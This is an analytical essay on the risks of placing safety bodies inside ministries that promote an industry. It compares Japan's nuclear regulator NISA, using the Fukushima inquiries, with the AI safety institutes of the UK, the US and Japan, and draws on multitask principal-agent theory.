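# Housing safety regulators in ministries that promote an industry, from NISA to AI safety institutes

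## NISA, its ministry and the AI safety institutes

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) runs Japan's industrial and energy policy. From 2001 to 2012 it also contained the nuclear safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), so the same minister was responsible for both the supply of nuclear electricity and the safety of the reactors. That arrangement ended after the meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011.

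Since late 2023, several governments have set up small public bodies, most of them called AI safety institutes, to test advanced artificial intelligence for dangerous capabilities. The first three went into ministries that also promote the AI industry. In Japan the ministry is again METI, which, with the Digital Agency, oversees IPA, the public agency that houses the secretariat of Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI).

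### METI and its nuclear regulator

METI replaced the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) on 6 January 2001, in a reorganisation of the central government. Its duty in energy was to secure a stable and efficient supply, including nuclear power. Nuclear stations then produced about a third of Japan's electricity, and before the accident the government planned to raise the share to half, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Launches New Nuclear Safety Agency* (2012).

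Japan combined nuclear promotion and licensing in the same government bodies long before NISA existed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the arrangement in *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*. MITI was already responsible for developing nuclear power when, in 1978, parliament also made its minister the licensing authority for commercial reactors. Research reactors and fuel plants came under the Science and Technology Agency, which also served as secretariat to the commission that directed nuclear development.

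On 30 September 1999, an accident at a small nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, run by a company named JCO, killed two workers and exposed hundreds of other people to raised doses of radiation. It was Japan's worst nuclear accident up to then. JCO's staff had used unsafe procedures, but the IAEA also lists failures by the Science and Technology Agency, which had not properly assessed the plant's hazards when licensing it and had then missed the violations during inspections. The government was already planning its 2001 reorganisation, mostly to save money and work more efficiently, and used it to rebuild nuclear regulation as well. It moved regulation of fuel plants from the Science and Technology Agency to a new body, NISA, which would also regulate commercial reactors. About 90 of NISA's first 260 employees came from the old agency. The government placed NISA inside METI's Agency for Natural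 Resources and Energy, the office that planned the national energy supply.

NISA had real powers. The Government of Japan's *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan for Second Review Meeting* (2001), which NISA drafted for the other members of an international safety treaty, describes them. NISA examined the site, structure and equipment of a proposed reactor before the operator could get a licence, then approved the detailed construction plan, inspected the building work and approved the operating rules. It inspected running commercial reactors at least every thirteen months, and inspectors who lived near the plant checked four times a year that the operator was following the rules. If an operator defied an order or left out required safety measures, NISA could shut the plant for up to a year or cancel its licence. It could also order repairs to equipment that fell short of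 the technical standards. Operators who ignored a shutdown order risked fines and prison. But the law made the minister of METI the "competent minister" for all of this, and NISA held its authority under that minister.

Japan also had a Nuclear Safety Commission outside METI, which reviewed NISA's licensing examinations and could require reports from it. The prime minister appointed its five members with parliament's consent. After the JCO accident, the government raised the commission's staff from 20 to 92. But the commission's role was advisory, and METI still decided whether to grant a licence.

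On 11 March 2011 a magnitude-9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan, and the tsunami that followed disabled the backup generators at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down. By June the ruling party was calling for NISA to be separated from METI, as The Japan Times reported, and in August the government announced that it would design a new regulatory structure. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in July 2012 that the accident was "manmade" and blamed collusion between regulators and industry, according to Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators*. NISA's successor, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), began work on 19 September 2012 (Yurman, 2012, *Japan launches nuclear safety agency*). The government attached the five-member commission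 to the Environment Ministry to avoid NISA's cosy ties with the industry, according to The Japan Times' *NRA gets strict, must prove credibility* (2013).

### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government body of technical specialists who study the risks of the most advanced AI systems. It mainly runs safety evaluations, which test whether a model could, for instance, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whether it can act on its own in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether its safeguards hold when users try to get round them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) also lists research, work on standards and international cooperation among the institutes' activities, and notes that the early institutes deliberately stayed small and specialised.

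AI safety institutes follow a British model. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The OECD policy database entry *AI Security Institute* (2026) lists it as the world's first government-backed AI safety body. The UK renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States also announced an institute in November 2023, and METI launched J-AISI on 14 February 2024. The three were unequal from the start. In 2024 the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. J-AISI planned to use evaluations from abroad and do no research and development itself.

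Other governments followed, and in May 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an international network of these bodies. Its initial members were nine countries and the European Union, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS. The members have since dropped "safety" from its title too, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

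Governments placed the first three AI safety institutes in ministries with an economic mission. The UK put its institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The United States chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce, and Japan chose IPA, whose English name was then the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The most likely reason is that such agencies already tested software and wrote standards, so a new team could start quickly inside one. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) is consistent with this explanation, as the ministry offered the knowledge and the domestic and foreign networks it had built through IPA and a national industrial research institute.

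Growth was also part of the purpose, at least in Britain, where the government announced the original taskforce with a promise to "Help UK Build and Adopt next Generation of Safe AI". Another reason was probably access to models, because companies hand them over voluntarily and an institute can ask more easily from within a ministry on good terms with the industry.

A government can quickly change where a safety institute sits. In July 2026 a new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the technology department, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how responsibility for economy-wide AI adoption went to the business department. This seems to separate safety from promotion only partly, because the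 same transfer gave the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI strategy and for spreading AI through the public sector, and a new AI taskforce at the centre has growth among its aims.

### Regulators and evaluators

NISA was a regulator, a body with legal power to license, order, inspect or penalise. The first AI safety institutes are evaluators, which test and advise but cannot compel anyone. They can neither make a company pause a release nor punish it for going ahead. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls this limit structural. The European Union's AI Office both enforces the EU's AI law and evaluates models.

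The British institute depends on goodwill to test models before release, because no law entitles it to see them. Its tests had found dozens of vulnerabilities. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The British regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A nuclear operator that kept NISA's inspectors out of a plant in this way would have broken the law.

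The difference affects how a ministry could weaken the body. To weaken a regulator, it has to prevent or delay a formal act, such as a shutdown order, and people can later ask why that act never came. An evaluator produces information, so a ministry can weaken it by steering the choice of tests or withholding the results, and outsiders may never find out. However, an evaluator issues no licences, so pressure on it cannot by itself put a dangerous product on the market with the state's formal approval.

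Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees rather than the public's, is a separate problem from control by a ministry, though the two often occur together. The pressure comes from companies and can reach a regulator outside any ministry, for example when its officials hope for jobs at the firms they inspect. The Japanese word *amakudari* ("descent from heaven") describes the custom of senior officials retiring into prominent posts in the public or private sector. Daniel Aldrich, a Purdue University scholar of disaster recovery, pointed out in the Scientific American article that the custom is not specific to Japan.

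Evaluators face a version of capture too. Araujo and colleagues observe that the institutes' closeness to AI companies has been productive but might affect their impartiality. They also think that being part of a government may have made this risk lower than it would be for an industry-run body. Capture alone therefore cannot justify moving a safety body out of its ministry, because the body would still work with the companies afterwards.

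### Separation on paper and in practice

Legal separation makes the safety body a different organisation on paper from the one that promotes the industry, while separation in practice gives it different staff, funding and incentives. A government can have either kind of separation without much of the other.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires "effective separation" between the functions of the regulator and those of any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. In its 2001 report under the treaty, which NISA drafted, the Government of Japan stated that NISA's creation achieved this separation both "de jure" and "de facto". The legal claim had some basis. NISA had its own name, nine divisions working on nuclear safety and around 270 staff for that work. The treaty also requires separation only between functions, and does not forbid putting both functions in one ministry.

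The report gives little evidence that NISA was separate in practice. It describes new staff and a clearer line of responsibility, but that line ran to the minister who was also in charge of energy supply. NISA had recruited 55 people from industry for their experience in design and operation. This was a sensible way to get expertise, but it also meant that a fifth of its nuclear staff had recently worked in the industry it regulated. NISA prepared the report with the cooperation of the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the utilities' association. None of this proves that METI or the utilities distorted any decision, but it shows that a government can in good faith describe a regulator as separate when most of what would make it separate in practice is missing. After the accident, critics thought NISA's position inside METI left it too little independence, according to World Nuclear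 News' *New Japanese regulator takes over*.

Practice can depart from the organisation chart in other ways too. The American institute began in the Department of Commerce, but by November 2026 staff at the US testing centre were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Judging its independence by then would have meant examining its relationship with the White House rather than its place in the Commerce Department.

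### Six lines of control

A host ministry, meaning the ministry that a safety body sits in or under, has six ways to influence what that body does. Separating them makes it easier to compare NISA with the AI bodies.

1. Appointments: the ministry chooses, renews or removes the body's head, much as a football club that hired its own referee could drop him after an unwelcome penalty.
2. Staff: the body's employees come from the ministry and expect to go back there, like a teacher on loan to an exam board who has to mark the papers of her own school.
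3. Money: the ministry decides how much the body can spend, as a house seller who pays for the survey can pay for an hour's visit or a full day's.
4. Mandate: the ministry defines what the body may look into and which other goals it must serve, as when a builder asks the site's safety officer to keep the project on schedule too.
5. Expertise and information: the body relies on the ministry, or on the industry that the ministry promotes, for what it knows, like a car buyer whose only mechanic works for the dealer.
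6. Control over publication and decisions: the ministry can hold back a report or has the final say on a ruling, as a newspaper owner can spike a bad review of a restaurant that buys advertising.

The first and last of these tend to leave traces, such as a dismissal or an unpublished report. The second may need no instruction, since an official who expects to return to the ministry can work out what would be unwelcome there. To show that a ministry has used a line of control, one needs evidence of particular decisions, because a statute or budget shows only that the ministry could use it.

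Such evidence exists for NISA because the accident led investigators to go through its records and question its officials. The AI bodies are younger, and most have no power to compel anyone. Are they tied to their host ministries in the same ways NISA was tied to METI? If so, which of the remedies Japan adopted in 2012 would work for a body that can only test and advise?

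## How METI's control affected NISA's work

Most of what outsiders know about how NISA worked inside METI comes from four inquiries into the Fukushima accident. The harshest was by parliament's Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), a panel of ten outside experts that started work in December 2011 and reported in July 2012. The commission held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people and had the legal power to demand documents, according to *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), the English summary of its findings. It blamed the accident on collusion and called the regulators' independence "a mockery".

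The charge of collusion covers METI, the utilities and the regulators together, so identifying METI's part requires examining each of the six lines of control separately.

### The six lines of control at NISA

In Japan a minister usually appoints the head of an agency attached to the ministry, so METI's minister would have chosen NISA's director-general. NISA had six directors-general in under twelve years. In *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body*, Morimoto and Sawada (2021) compare this turnover, about one every two years, with the five-year terms of US Nuclear Regulatory Commission members and the seven years that heads of Sweden's regulator stayed on average. Three people ran NISA between 2006, when Japan revised its earthquake guidelines for reactors, and the accident. NAIIC's conclusions include no case of a minister removing a director-general for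 being too strict. The evidence supports a more ordinary harm, that directors-general left before they could finish long programmes of safety work.

METI also rotated NISA's staff. The most detailed account is in the Cabinet Secretariat's *Ⅴ 事故の未然防止、被害の拡大防止に関連して検討する必要がある事項*, a chapter from the final report of the government's own inquiry. NISA hired its technical specialists itself, but METI recruited the other officials and transferred them under ministry-wide rules, usually after two or three years. The inquiry found that this made it hard for NISA to build expertise, although METI tried to bring suitable officials back in more senior posts. It also noted that cabinet policy encouraged regular transfers throughout the civil service, partly because keeping someone in one post too long also causes problems.

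Investigators documented the loss of expertise. It is a reasonable inference that officials also went easy on the utilities because they expected to return to METI, where their next job could be in an office that promoted nuclear power. Some senior officials later went to work for the utilities, including the head of the energy agency that housed NISA, who became a TEPCO adviser four months after retiring, The Washington Times (2011) reported.

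There is much less evidence about money. NISA was part of METI, so METI presumably prepared its budget request, but the inquiries' main findings do not include METI using the budget to restrain it. On budgets, the government inquiry's English summary, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012), asks only for an examination of how large a budget a nuclear regulator needs. The staff numbers do not suggest that NISA was deliberately kept short of resources either. When the government created NISA, it nearly doubled the nuclear safety staff, from about 140, and doubled the number stationed near the plants to around 100.

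Even so, NISA could not keep up with its work. In 2005 one of its expert panels began studying how to use risk estimates in regulation. The panel stopped work in November 2006 and did not resume for almost four years, because staff were busy with a nationwide check for falsified data at power stations. The Investigation Committee regarded the staff shortage as a problem of the whole Japanese government.

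Part of NISA's trouble was its mandate, which covered industrial as well as nuclear safety, so an accident at a petrochemical complex or a series of faulty gas water heaters took up its director-general's time. NAIIC also found that the main purpose of the nuclear laws was to promote nuclear energy, but parliament had passed those laws, and they would have applied to a regulator in any ministry. It is harder to establish whether the minister's duty to maintain the electricity supply made NISA more reluctant to shut a reactor. NAIIC found that regulators and operators had in effect agreed that the reactors "will not be stopped", which it attributed to an interest they shared. Both had assured the public for years that nuclear power was safe, and a shutdown on safety grounds would have helped people suing to close the plants.

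Investigators found the most evidence about expertise, for which NISA depended mainly on the utilities. NAIIC found that the utilities knew far more about their reactors than the regulators did and used this advantage to delay or soften new rules, mostly through their association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. Before introducing a rule, the regulators would ask the operators about their intentions. NISA estimated possible tsunami heights using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. NAIIC concluded that the power companies had been improperly involved in choosing that method, and NISA never examined whether it was valid.

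METI also affected NISA's work less directly, through the utilities. NAIIC's full Japanese report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, traces the utilities' power over the regulators to their close relationship with METI, which both supervised the electricity business and promoted nuclear energy. A NISA official who resisted a utility would have been opposing a company that the rest of the ministry worked with every day.

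The last form of control is over publication and decisions. The law would have let METI's minister block NISA, but NAIIC's conclusions describe no order that NISA wanted to issue and METI stopped. They show that NISA withheld information on its own account. It published nothing about its discussions with TEPCO on tsunamis and kept no records of them. During the accident, according to a TEPCO note, it banned the company from announcing that pressure was rising in reactor 3. The missing records make it hard to rule out that someone at METI discouraged NISA in conversation.

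### Earthquake and tsunami protection at Fukushima Daiichi

Construction of Fukushima Daiichi began in 1967, in an area that experts thought had little seismic activity. The designers of the first reactors allowed for a maximum ground acceleration of 265 gal, about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. NAIIC called this remarkably low.

In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, the advisory body outside METI, issued stricter earthquake guidelines. NISA told every nuclear operator to check its existing reactors against them, a procedure called the back-check. TEPCO gave June 2009 as the date for its final report.

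Since 2006, NISA and TEPCO had also shared information that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. Both understood that a wave higher than the civil engineers' estimate could knock out the seawater pumps, which might lead to reactor core damage. That year TEPCO's nuclear engineering department simulated a larger tsunami than the company had previously assumed. Senior managers rejected the result as "academic", according to *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of the four inquiries.

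In July 2007 an earthquake caused a fire at another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. NISA responded by giving priority to the buildings and structures that mattered most for safety. This was sensible, but it meant that the operators' interim reports dealt only with shaking. According to the Cabinet Secretariat chapter, the tsunami assessment, which was also part of the back-check, had to wait for the final reports.

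TEPCO submitted an interim report on reactor 5 in March 2008. In it, TEPCO now assumed a ground acceleration of 600 gal and stated that the reactor was safe, but the report covered only the reactor building and seven of the many other important installations. NISA accepted it in 2009. In June 2009, when the final report was due, TEPCO submitted only similarly limited interim reports on the other five reactors. It then postponed the final report to January 2016 without asking anyone.

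By this time TEPCO had learned from the checks that the plant needed many reinforcements, and NISA knew this too. NISA held that TEPCO should do the work on its own initiative. It also knew that TEPCO was putting off tsunami protection, but it gave no specific instructions about either problem. When the earthquake struck in March 2011, TEPCO had not reinforced reactors 1 to 3 at all. The ground around the main buildings was 10 metres above sea level, and the tsunami flooded the site to about 14 metres.

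Enforcing the deadline might not have helped unless NISA had also questioned the civil engineers' method for assessing tsunamis, which it had already accepted. The inquiries disagree on whether the earthquake itself did serious damage. NAIIC thought it might have caused a small leak of cooling water in reactor 1, while the other three attributed the loss of vital equipment to the tsunami. If those three are right, stronger pipes and supports would have made little difference. The delay could still have been decisive, because the tsunami assessment had been left to the same final report. But a report delivered on time would probably have relied on the accepted method and might well have concluded that the plant was safe from tsunamis.

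### The American measures against a total loss of power

A reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down, and the pumps and valves that cool it need electricity. In a station blackout, the plant loses both grid power and its emergency generators. From 1977, Japanese guidelines required a plant to cope with a blackout of about 30 minutes. In 1988 the United States introduced a longer requirement, and all its plants became able to last more than four hours, as Morimoto and Sawada describe. The Japanese authorities considered a similar requirement but decided against it, partly because Japan's grid was so reliable, and left preparation for longer blackouts to the utilities.

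In 1991 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission recommended that operators rely on their technical competence to decide how to manage severe accidents, without detailed regulation. In 1993 the commission took the view that plants did not need to prepare for long blackouts, and it had the operators write the justification. NAIIC's English summary attributes the 1993 episode to NISA, which did not exist until 2001. The full Japanese report attributes it to the commission.

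After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider what would happen if terrorists disabled a plant. In February 2002 it drew up new requirements, known as B.5.b after their place in a security order. Every American plant had to keep equipment and trained staff ready for the loss of all electrical power. The Americans were planning for an attack, but the same preparations would be just as useful after a flood.

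NISA learned of the B.5.b measures but did not require them in Japan or tell the utilities about them. TEPCO therefore had no chance to adopt them voluntarily, whereas NISA had let it decide when to carry out the earthquake reinforcements. Secrecy may have been part of the reason, since some of the information was sensitive. NAIIC accepted this, but thought NISA could have passed on the parts that the operators needed.

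Conditions at Fukushima Daiichi were close to those B.5.b was written for. Seawater disabled the generators and the batteries of reactors 1 and 2, so the control rooms lost their instruments and lights. Workers trying to release pressure from reactor 1 had to study an accident manual by torchlight, and some of its diagrams were missing. NAIIC concluded that the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed on the B.5.b measures and TEPCO had put them in place.

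In its inquiry, TEPCO also said that the measures might have stopped the accident from developing as it did. The company had an interest in saying so, because it moved some of the blame to NISA. TEPCO had also shown little enthusiasm for voluntary safety work elsewhere, so merely telling it about B.5.b might have achieved nothing. Morimoto and Sawada think a stricter blackout rule might not have prevented the accident, though the operators would probably have responded better.

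Neither NAIIC nor the government's inquiry describes METI telling NISA not to share B.5.b. NAIIC blamed a general reluctance among the regulators to adopt knowledge from abroad. According to the Cabinet Secretariat chapter, NISA's foreign contacts were weak because it could not spare staff for more exchanges with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When NISA was too busy to attend international meetings on safety standards, staff from a technical support organisation sometimes went instead. Replacing officials every two or three years probably weakened these contacts further.

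### Where the four inquiries differ

The government's inquiry interviewed 772 people, mostly in private, and had no legal power to make anyone cooperate. Its conclusions were milder than NAIIC's. The inquiry found it "difficult to say" that NISA had done enough to prevent accidents, and attributed this mostly to a lack of staff and to a string of scandals and earthquakes that had kept them busy. It said little about collusion, and even suggested that NISA had been independent in substance despite being part of METI's energy agency, because the Nuclear Safety Commission checked its work. It still recommended separating the next regulator from the promotion of nuclear power.

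A private think tank ran another inquiry, led by the former newspaper editor Yoichi Funabashi. Its investigators interviewed more than 300 people, but TEPCO's top executives refused to take part. The investigators went back to the 1950s to explain how officials and companies came to believe in a "safety myth", the idea that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. They also stressed that the regulators had far fewer resources than the utilities and that responsibilities were unclear. METI and the science ministry both promoted nuclear power and influenced its regulation, while NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission had overlapping duties. On this account, taking NISA out of METI would have solved only part of the problem.

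TEPCO's report, written by eight of its own employees, differed from the others. In it, the company argued that nobody could have anticipated a tsunami of that size, and that its safety measures had all passed government inspections. The second point is weaker as a defense because it is also evidence of how undemanding the inspections were. After public criticism, TEPCO abandoned many of these positions in late 2012 and early 2013 and accepted findings of negligence from the other inquiries.

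NAIIC's account of collusion deserves the most weight because its investigators could compel NISA to hand over documents, and did so after NISA ignored several requests. The account is also more credible because it went against the interests of the party that had pushed for the inquiry. The Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed Japan for most of the nuclear era, wanted a parliamentary inquiry because it feared that the government's own inquiry would blame the party's past administrations. NAIIC criticised the party's decades in power more severely than the government's inquiry did.

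NAIIC describes METI's role mainly as an aggravating factor. Its Japanese report gives several reasons, without ranking them, why the regulators resisted stricter rules: they knew less than the operators, they feared lawsuits over plants they had already declared safe, and NISA belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power.

### The Nuclear Safety Commission as a test

If NISA failed because it was in METI, a safety body outside METI should have done better. The Nuclear Safety Commission, in the Cabinet Office, was such a body. The government created it in 1978 to separate safety from the commission that planned nuclear development. Unlike ordinary advisory councils, it could make formal recommendations to ministries through the prime minister. Its guidelines are the fairest basis for judging it because it wrote them itself.

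The Nuclear Safety Commission's guidelines were often weak or out of date. The commission was responsible for the 1993 position on blackouts and for the 1964 guideline on where to build reactors. It tried to revise the 1964 guideline from 1979 to 1985 and again from 1992 to 1997, without success, and gave up a third attempt after the 2011 accident. The new earthquake guidelines took more than five years. In February 2012 the commission's chairman, Haruki Madarame, admitted to NAIIC that the safety guidelines were defective, and apologised.

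Slowness and overwork explain some of this, but not what happened in 2006, when the commission began aligning its emergency guidelines with new international standards. One proposal was for a zone close to each plant where the authorities would take precautions early in an accident. NAIIC found that the commission feared alarming residents who had heard for years that the plants were safe. Although the commission had no duty to promote nuclear power, it also worried that residents' concern might turn into opposition to a project, then under way, to use plutonium fuel in ordinary reactors. After discussions between NISA and the commission, the guidelines did not directly include the zone.

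The weak rule on blackouts came from the commission, which was outside the ministry, and NISA inherited it. Where the commission had guidelines, NISA did not write its own standards and would wait for the commission to revise them. The key decisions were made in 1991 and 1993, at least eight years before NISA was created. METI's predecessor, MITI, was already licensing reactors then, so the promoting ministry did have a role in regulation.

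Still, comparing the two bodies does not cleanly isolate the effect of METI's control. The commission could only advise, and it spent much of its time checking how NISA had handled the latest scandal or earthquake. The utilities lobbied both bodies, which also shared people. Kenkichi Hirose, NISA's director-general from 2005 to 2007, was the commission's secretary general at another point in his career. Until 2005, outside specialists could sit on the commission's panels indefinitely, and some panel members moved on to the Atomic Energy Commission, which planned nuclear development.

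The commission's failure therefore shows that being outside METI was not enough to produce a good regulator. But METI could influence the commission through shared staff and the work NISA sent it, so the failure does not show that being inside METI did no harm.

From 2010, while NISA was still in METI, the regulators began moving towards compulsory rules for severe accidents, in step with other countries. The utilities then lobbied hard to slow them down. METI's control evidently did not prevent the regulators from wanting stricter rules, but they wanted them too late and faced an industry that had grown used to negotiating.

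### How much METI's control explains

According to Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown*, a regulator can fail because it lacks resources, because it is badly managed and technically weak, or because the industry has captured it. NISA had all three problems, and METI's control contributed to each to a different degree.

The clearest effect of METI's control was to weaken NISA's expertise. The ministry transferred officials just as they were becoming useful, and a regulator that hired its own staff for their whole careers would probably have known more. But weak expertise cannot be the full explanation either, because the Nuclear Safety Commission had panels of specialists, many of them university professors, and still let the operators write the reasons for ignoring long blackouts.

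Gaps in the law also held NISA back. Preparation for severe accidents was voluntary, the earthquake guidelines were the commission's internal rules, and new standards did not automatically apply to old reactors. A NISA official who wanted to force TEPCO to strengthen reactor 1 would have had to argue that a licensed plant was no longer safe enough, and opponents of nuclear power would have quoted that argument in court. Moving NISA to another ministry would not have removed that problem. METI could have proposed better laws, but it had little reason to because it wanted to raise nuclear power's share of electricity.

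TEPCO also bears much of the responsibility. The company's list of risks to its nuclear business included a loss of public trust and lower operating rates, but not a severe accident. International House of Japan (2026) notes that many of the reports on the accident criticised TEPCO's safety culture, above all its poor internal communication and its employees' habit of obeying superiors without question. NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed obedience and groupism in Japanese culture more broadly, and suggested that other Japanese people in the same jobs might have done no better. This explanation is hard to test, and because it would apply equally well to a failure in any Japanese organisation, it does not help explain why the nuclear regulators in particular did so badly.

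In NAIIC's account, the captured regulator stood between knowledgeable, persistent utilities and a ministry friendly to them. This could affect NISA's work without any orders from METI, because NISA could expect no support from its own minister in a dispute with TEPCO. This is an inference, but it fits the earthquake back-check well. NISA had started the back-check itself and knew that the work was necessary and late, but it lacked the will to insist on it. A director-general with a longer term and no ties to METI might have been more willing to insist.

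Making NISA independent would probably have done much less to prepare plants for blackouts. An independent NISA in 2001 would have inherited the commission's guidelines, the same reactors and many of the same staff, and it would still have relied on the utilities to tell it what was technically possible. It might have read B.5.b more carefully, but nothing in the inquiries' findings suggests that officials outside METI were any keener to learn that Japanese plants were unprepared. METI's control therefore partly explains why NISA failed to act on the risks it knew about, but it explains less of NISA's failure to find out about others.

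## Why promotion and safety conflict inside one organisation

The Fukushima inquiries describe no order from METI telling NISA to be lenient with the utilities, yet NISA did not insist on work it knew was necessary and overdue. Economists have a theory of how this can happen in an organisation where nobody gives such an order or wants an accident. It starts from the fact that some work is easier to measure than other work.

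### How rewarding one task weakens another

The standard version of the theory comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. They studied an employer who hires someone to do several tasks and cannot see how much effort goes into each. If a school pays its teachers by exam results, they will spend more time on what the exam tests and less on what it leaves out, such as encouraging curiosity. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and staff would respond strongly to a bonus.

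When one office both promotes an industry and regulates its safety, its promotion work is easier to measure. Anyone can count the reactors under construction or the electricity generated. Good safety work prevents accidents, but most years pass without an accident even when the work is careless. A minister who rewards visible results will therefore mostly reward promotion, perhaps without meaning to.

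An illustration with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. An official puts effort e₁ into promotion and e₂ into safety, and superiors reward each unit of effort at the rates b₁ and b₂. In government the reward is more likely to be a better post or a larger budget than a bonus. The official chooses e₁ and e₂ to maximise

b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ − (e₁² + e₂² + 2ke₁e₂)/2

The first two terms are the rewards, and the rest is the burden of the effort. The number k sets how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. If k is zero, the tasks do not affect each other. A positive k could mean that the tasks compete for time, or that an official who has spent a month persuading a town to accept a reactor finds it harder to announce that the reactor needs repairs.

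The official adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens when b₁ = e₁ + ke₂ and b₂ = e₂ + ke₁. Solving the two equations gives e₂ = (b₂ − kb₁)/(1 − k²). With k = 0.5 and the reward for safety fixed at 1, the results are:

| Reward for promotion (b₁) | Effort on promotion (e₁) | Effort on safety (e₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
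| 2 | 2 | 0 |

In this table, safety effort falls to zero only because promoting the industry is rewarded more; the reward for safety is never cut. An official whose only task was safety would choose e₂ = 1, however much a colleague was rewarded for promoting the industry.

This economic case for splitting an agency depends on k being positive. If k were −0.5, so that each task made the other easier, an official with both tasks and a reward of 1 for each would put 2 units of effort into safety. Taking away the promotional work would halve that effort. A negative k is plausible, since the surveys that a government carries out before leasing seabed for drilling also help its safety staff.

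In the example, safety effort can also be increased without reorganisation. If the reward for promoting the industry falls from 2 to 1, the same official in the same office raises safety effort from zero to 0.67. This is the logic behind Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage.

The example's most important omission is the minister above both bodies, who may still decide after a split how much to reward safety work. If the minister loses interest in safety and b₂ drops to 0.5, the specialist safety official chooses an effort of 0.5, less than the single official put into safety when the two rewards were equal. The example also compares one official with two, so some of the gain from splitting comes from hiring another person. It leaves out companies that offer officials jobs or withhold information. It assumes that officials care only about rewards, although many real engineers would work on safety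 without any. Effort is also different from knowledge, so NISA could have worked much harder with the tsunami method it had and still got the wrong answer.

### Agencies with several goals

Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, applied this theory to the US government in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure if pursuing it interferes with one that is easy to measure. His main case is the US Forest Service. Congress told it to look after wildlife, water and recreation as well as timber, but for decades it concentrated on timber, which it could count, and was slow to develop ways of measuring the state of wildlife.

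Civil servants rarely earn bonuses, so Biber looks at other incentives. Congress can call an agency's head to an unpleasant hearing, change the agency's budget or alter its responsibilities, and the president can block its plans or dismiss its political appointees. These tools are less precise than pay and take up politicians' time, but Biber argues that they are enough to produce the distortion. In Biber's account, this happens even when industry has not captured the agency and its staff sincerely want what Congress wants, as long as Congress cannot be sure of that and judges them by results.

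Biber also suggests that Congress may have been content with the high timber sales. Members kept asking for even higher sales during the budget process. If politicians privately prefer the measurable goal, an agency that neglects the other one is doing what they want, and reorganising it will not change their preference. The same could be true of any government that plans to expand an industry while declaring that safety comes first.

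Economists and political scientists most often recommend splitting conflicting goals between separate agencies. Biber sees advantages in this, especially when a goal is hard to measure. An agency with a single mission can recruit specialists who care about it, and has no competing goal to discourage it from finding better ways to measure its success. But he expects splitting to be useful only in limited circumstances, because many goals cannot be pursued separately. Separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land would constantly get in each other's way. The government would then need another agency to settle their disputes, and that agency would have the same conflicting goals.

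Instead of splitting an agency, lawmakers can take back the contested decision, as Congress did in 1964 when it reserved the power to create or abolish wilderness areas. They can also force the agency to study what it would rather ignore. Since 1970 American agencies have had to write an assessment before any action that would significantly affect the environment, though Biber found that this changed their behaviour mainly where outsiders kept pressing them, often by suing. A third option is to give another agency a say in the first one's decisions.

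The best evidence for giving a second agency a say comes from dam licensing. *Public Agencies As Lobbyists* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2005) examines the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses American hydroelectric dams and had long prioritised approving licences quickly. In 1986 Congress required it to take more serious account of comments from fish and wildlife agencies. Biber reports that the commission then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, and that this increase was correlated with greater participation by the wildlife agencies. The correlation does not establish that their participation caused the increase, partly because the study left out the possible effect of lawsuits.

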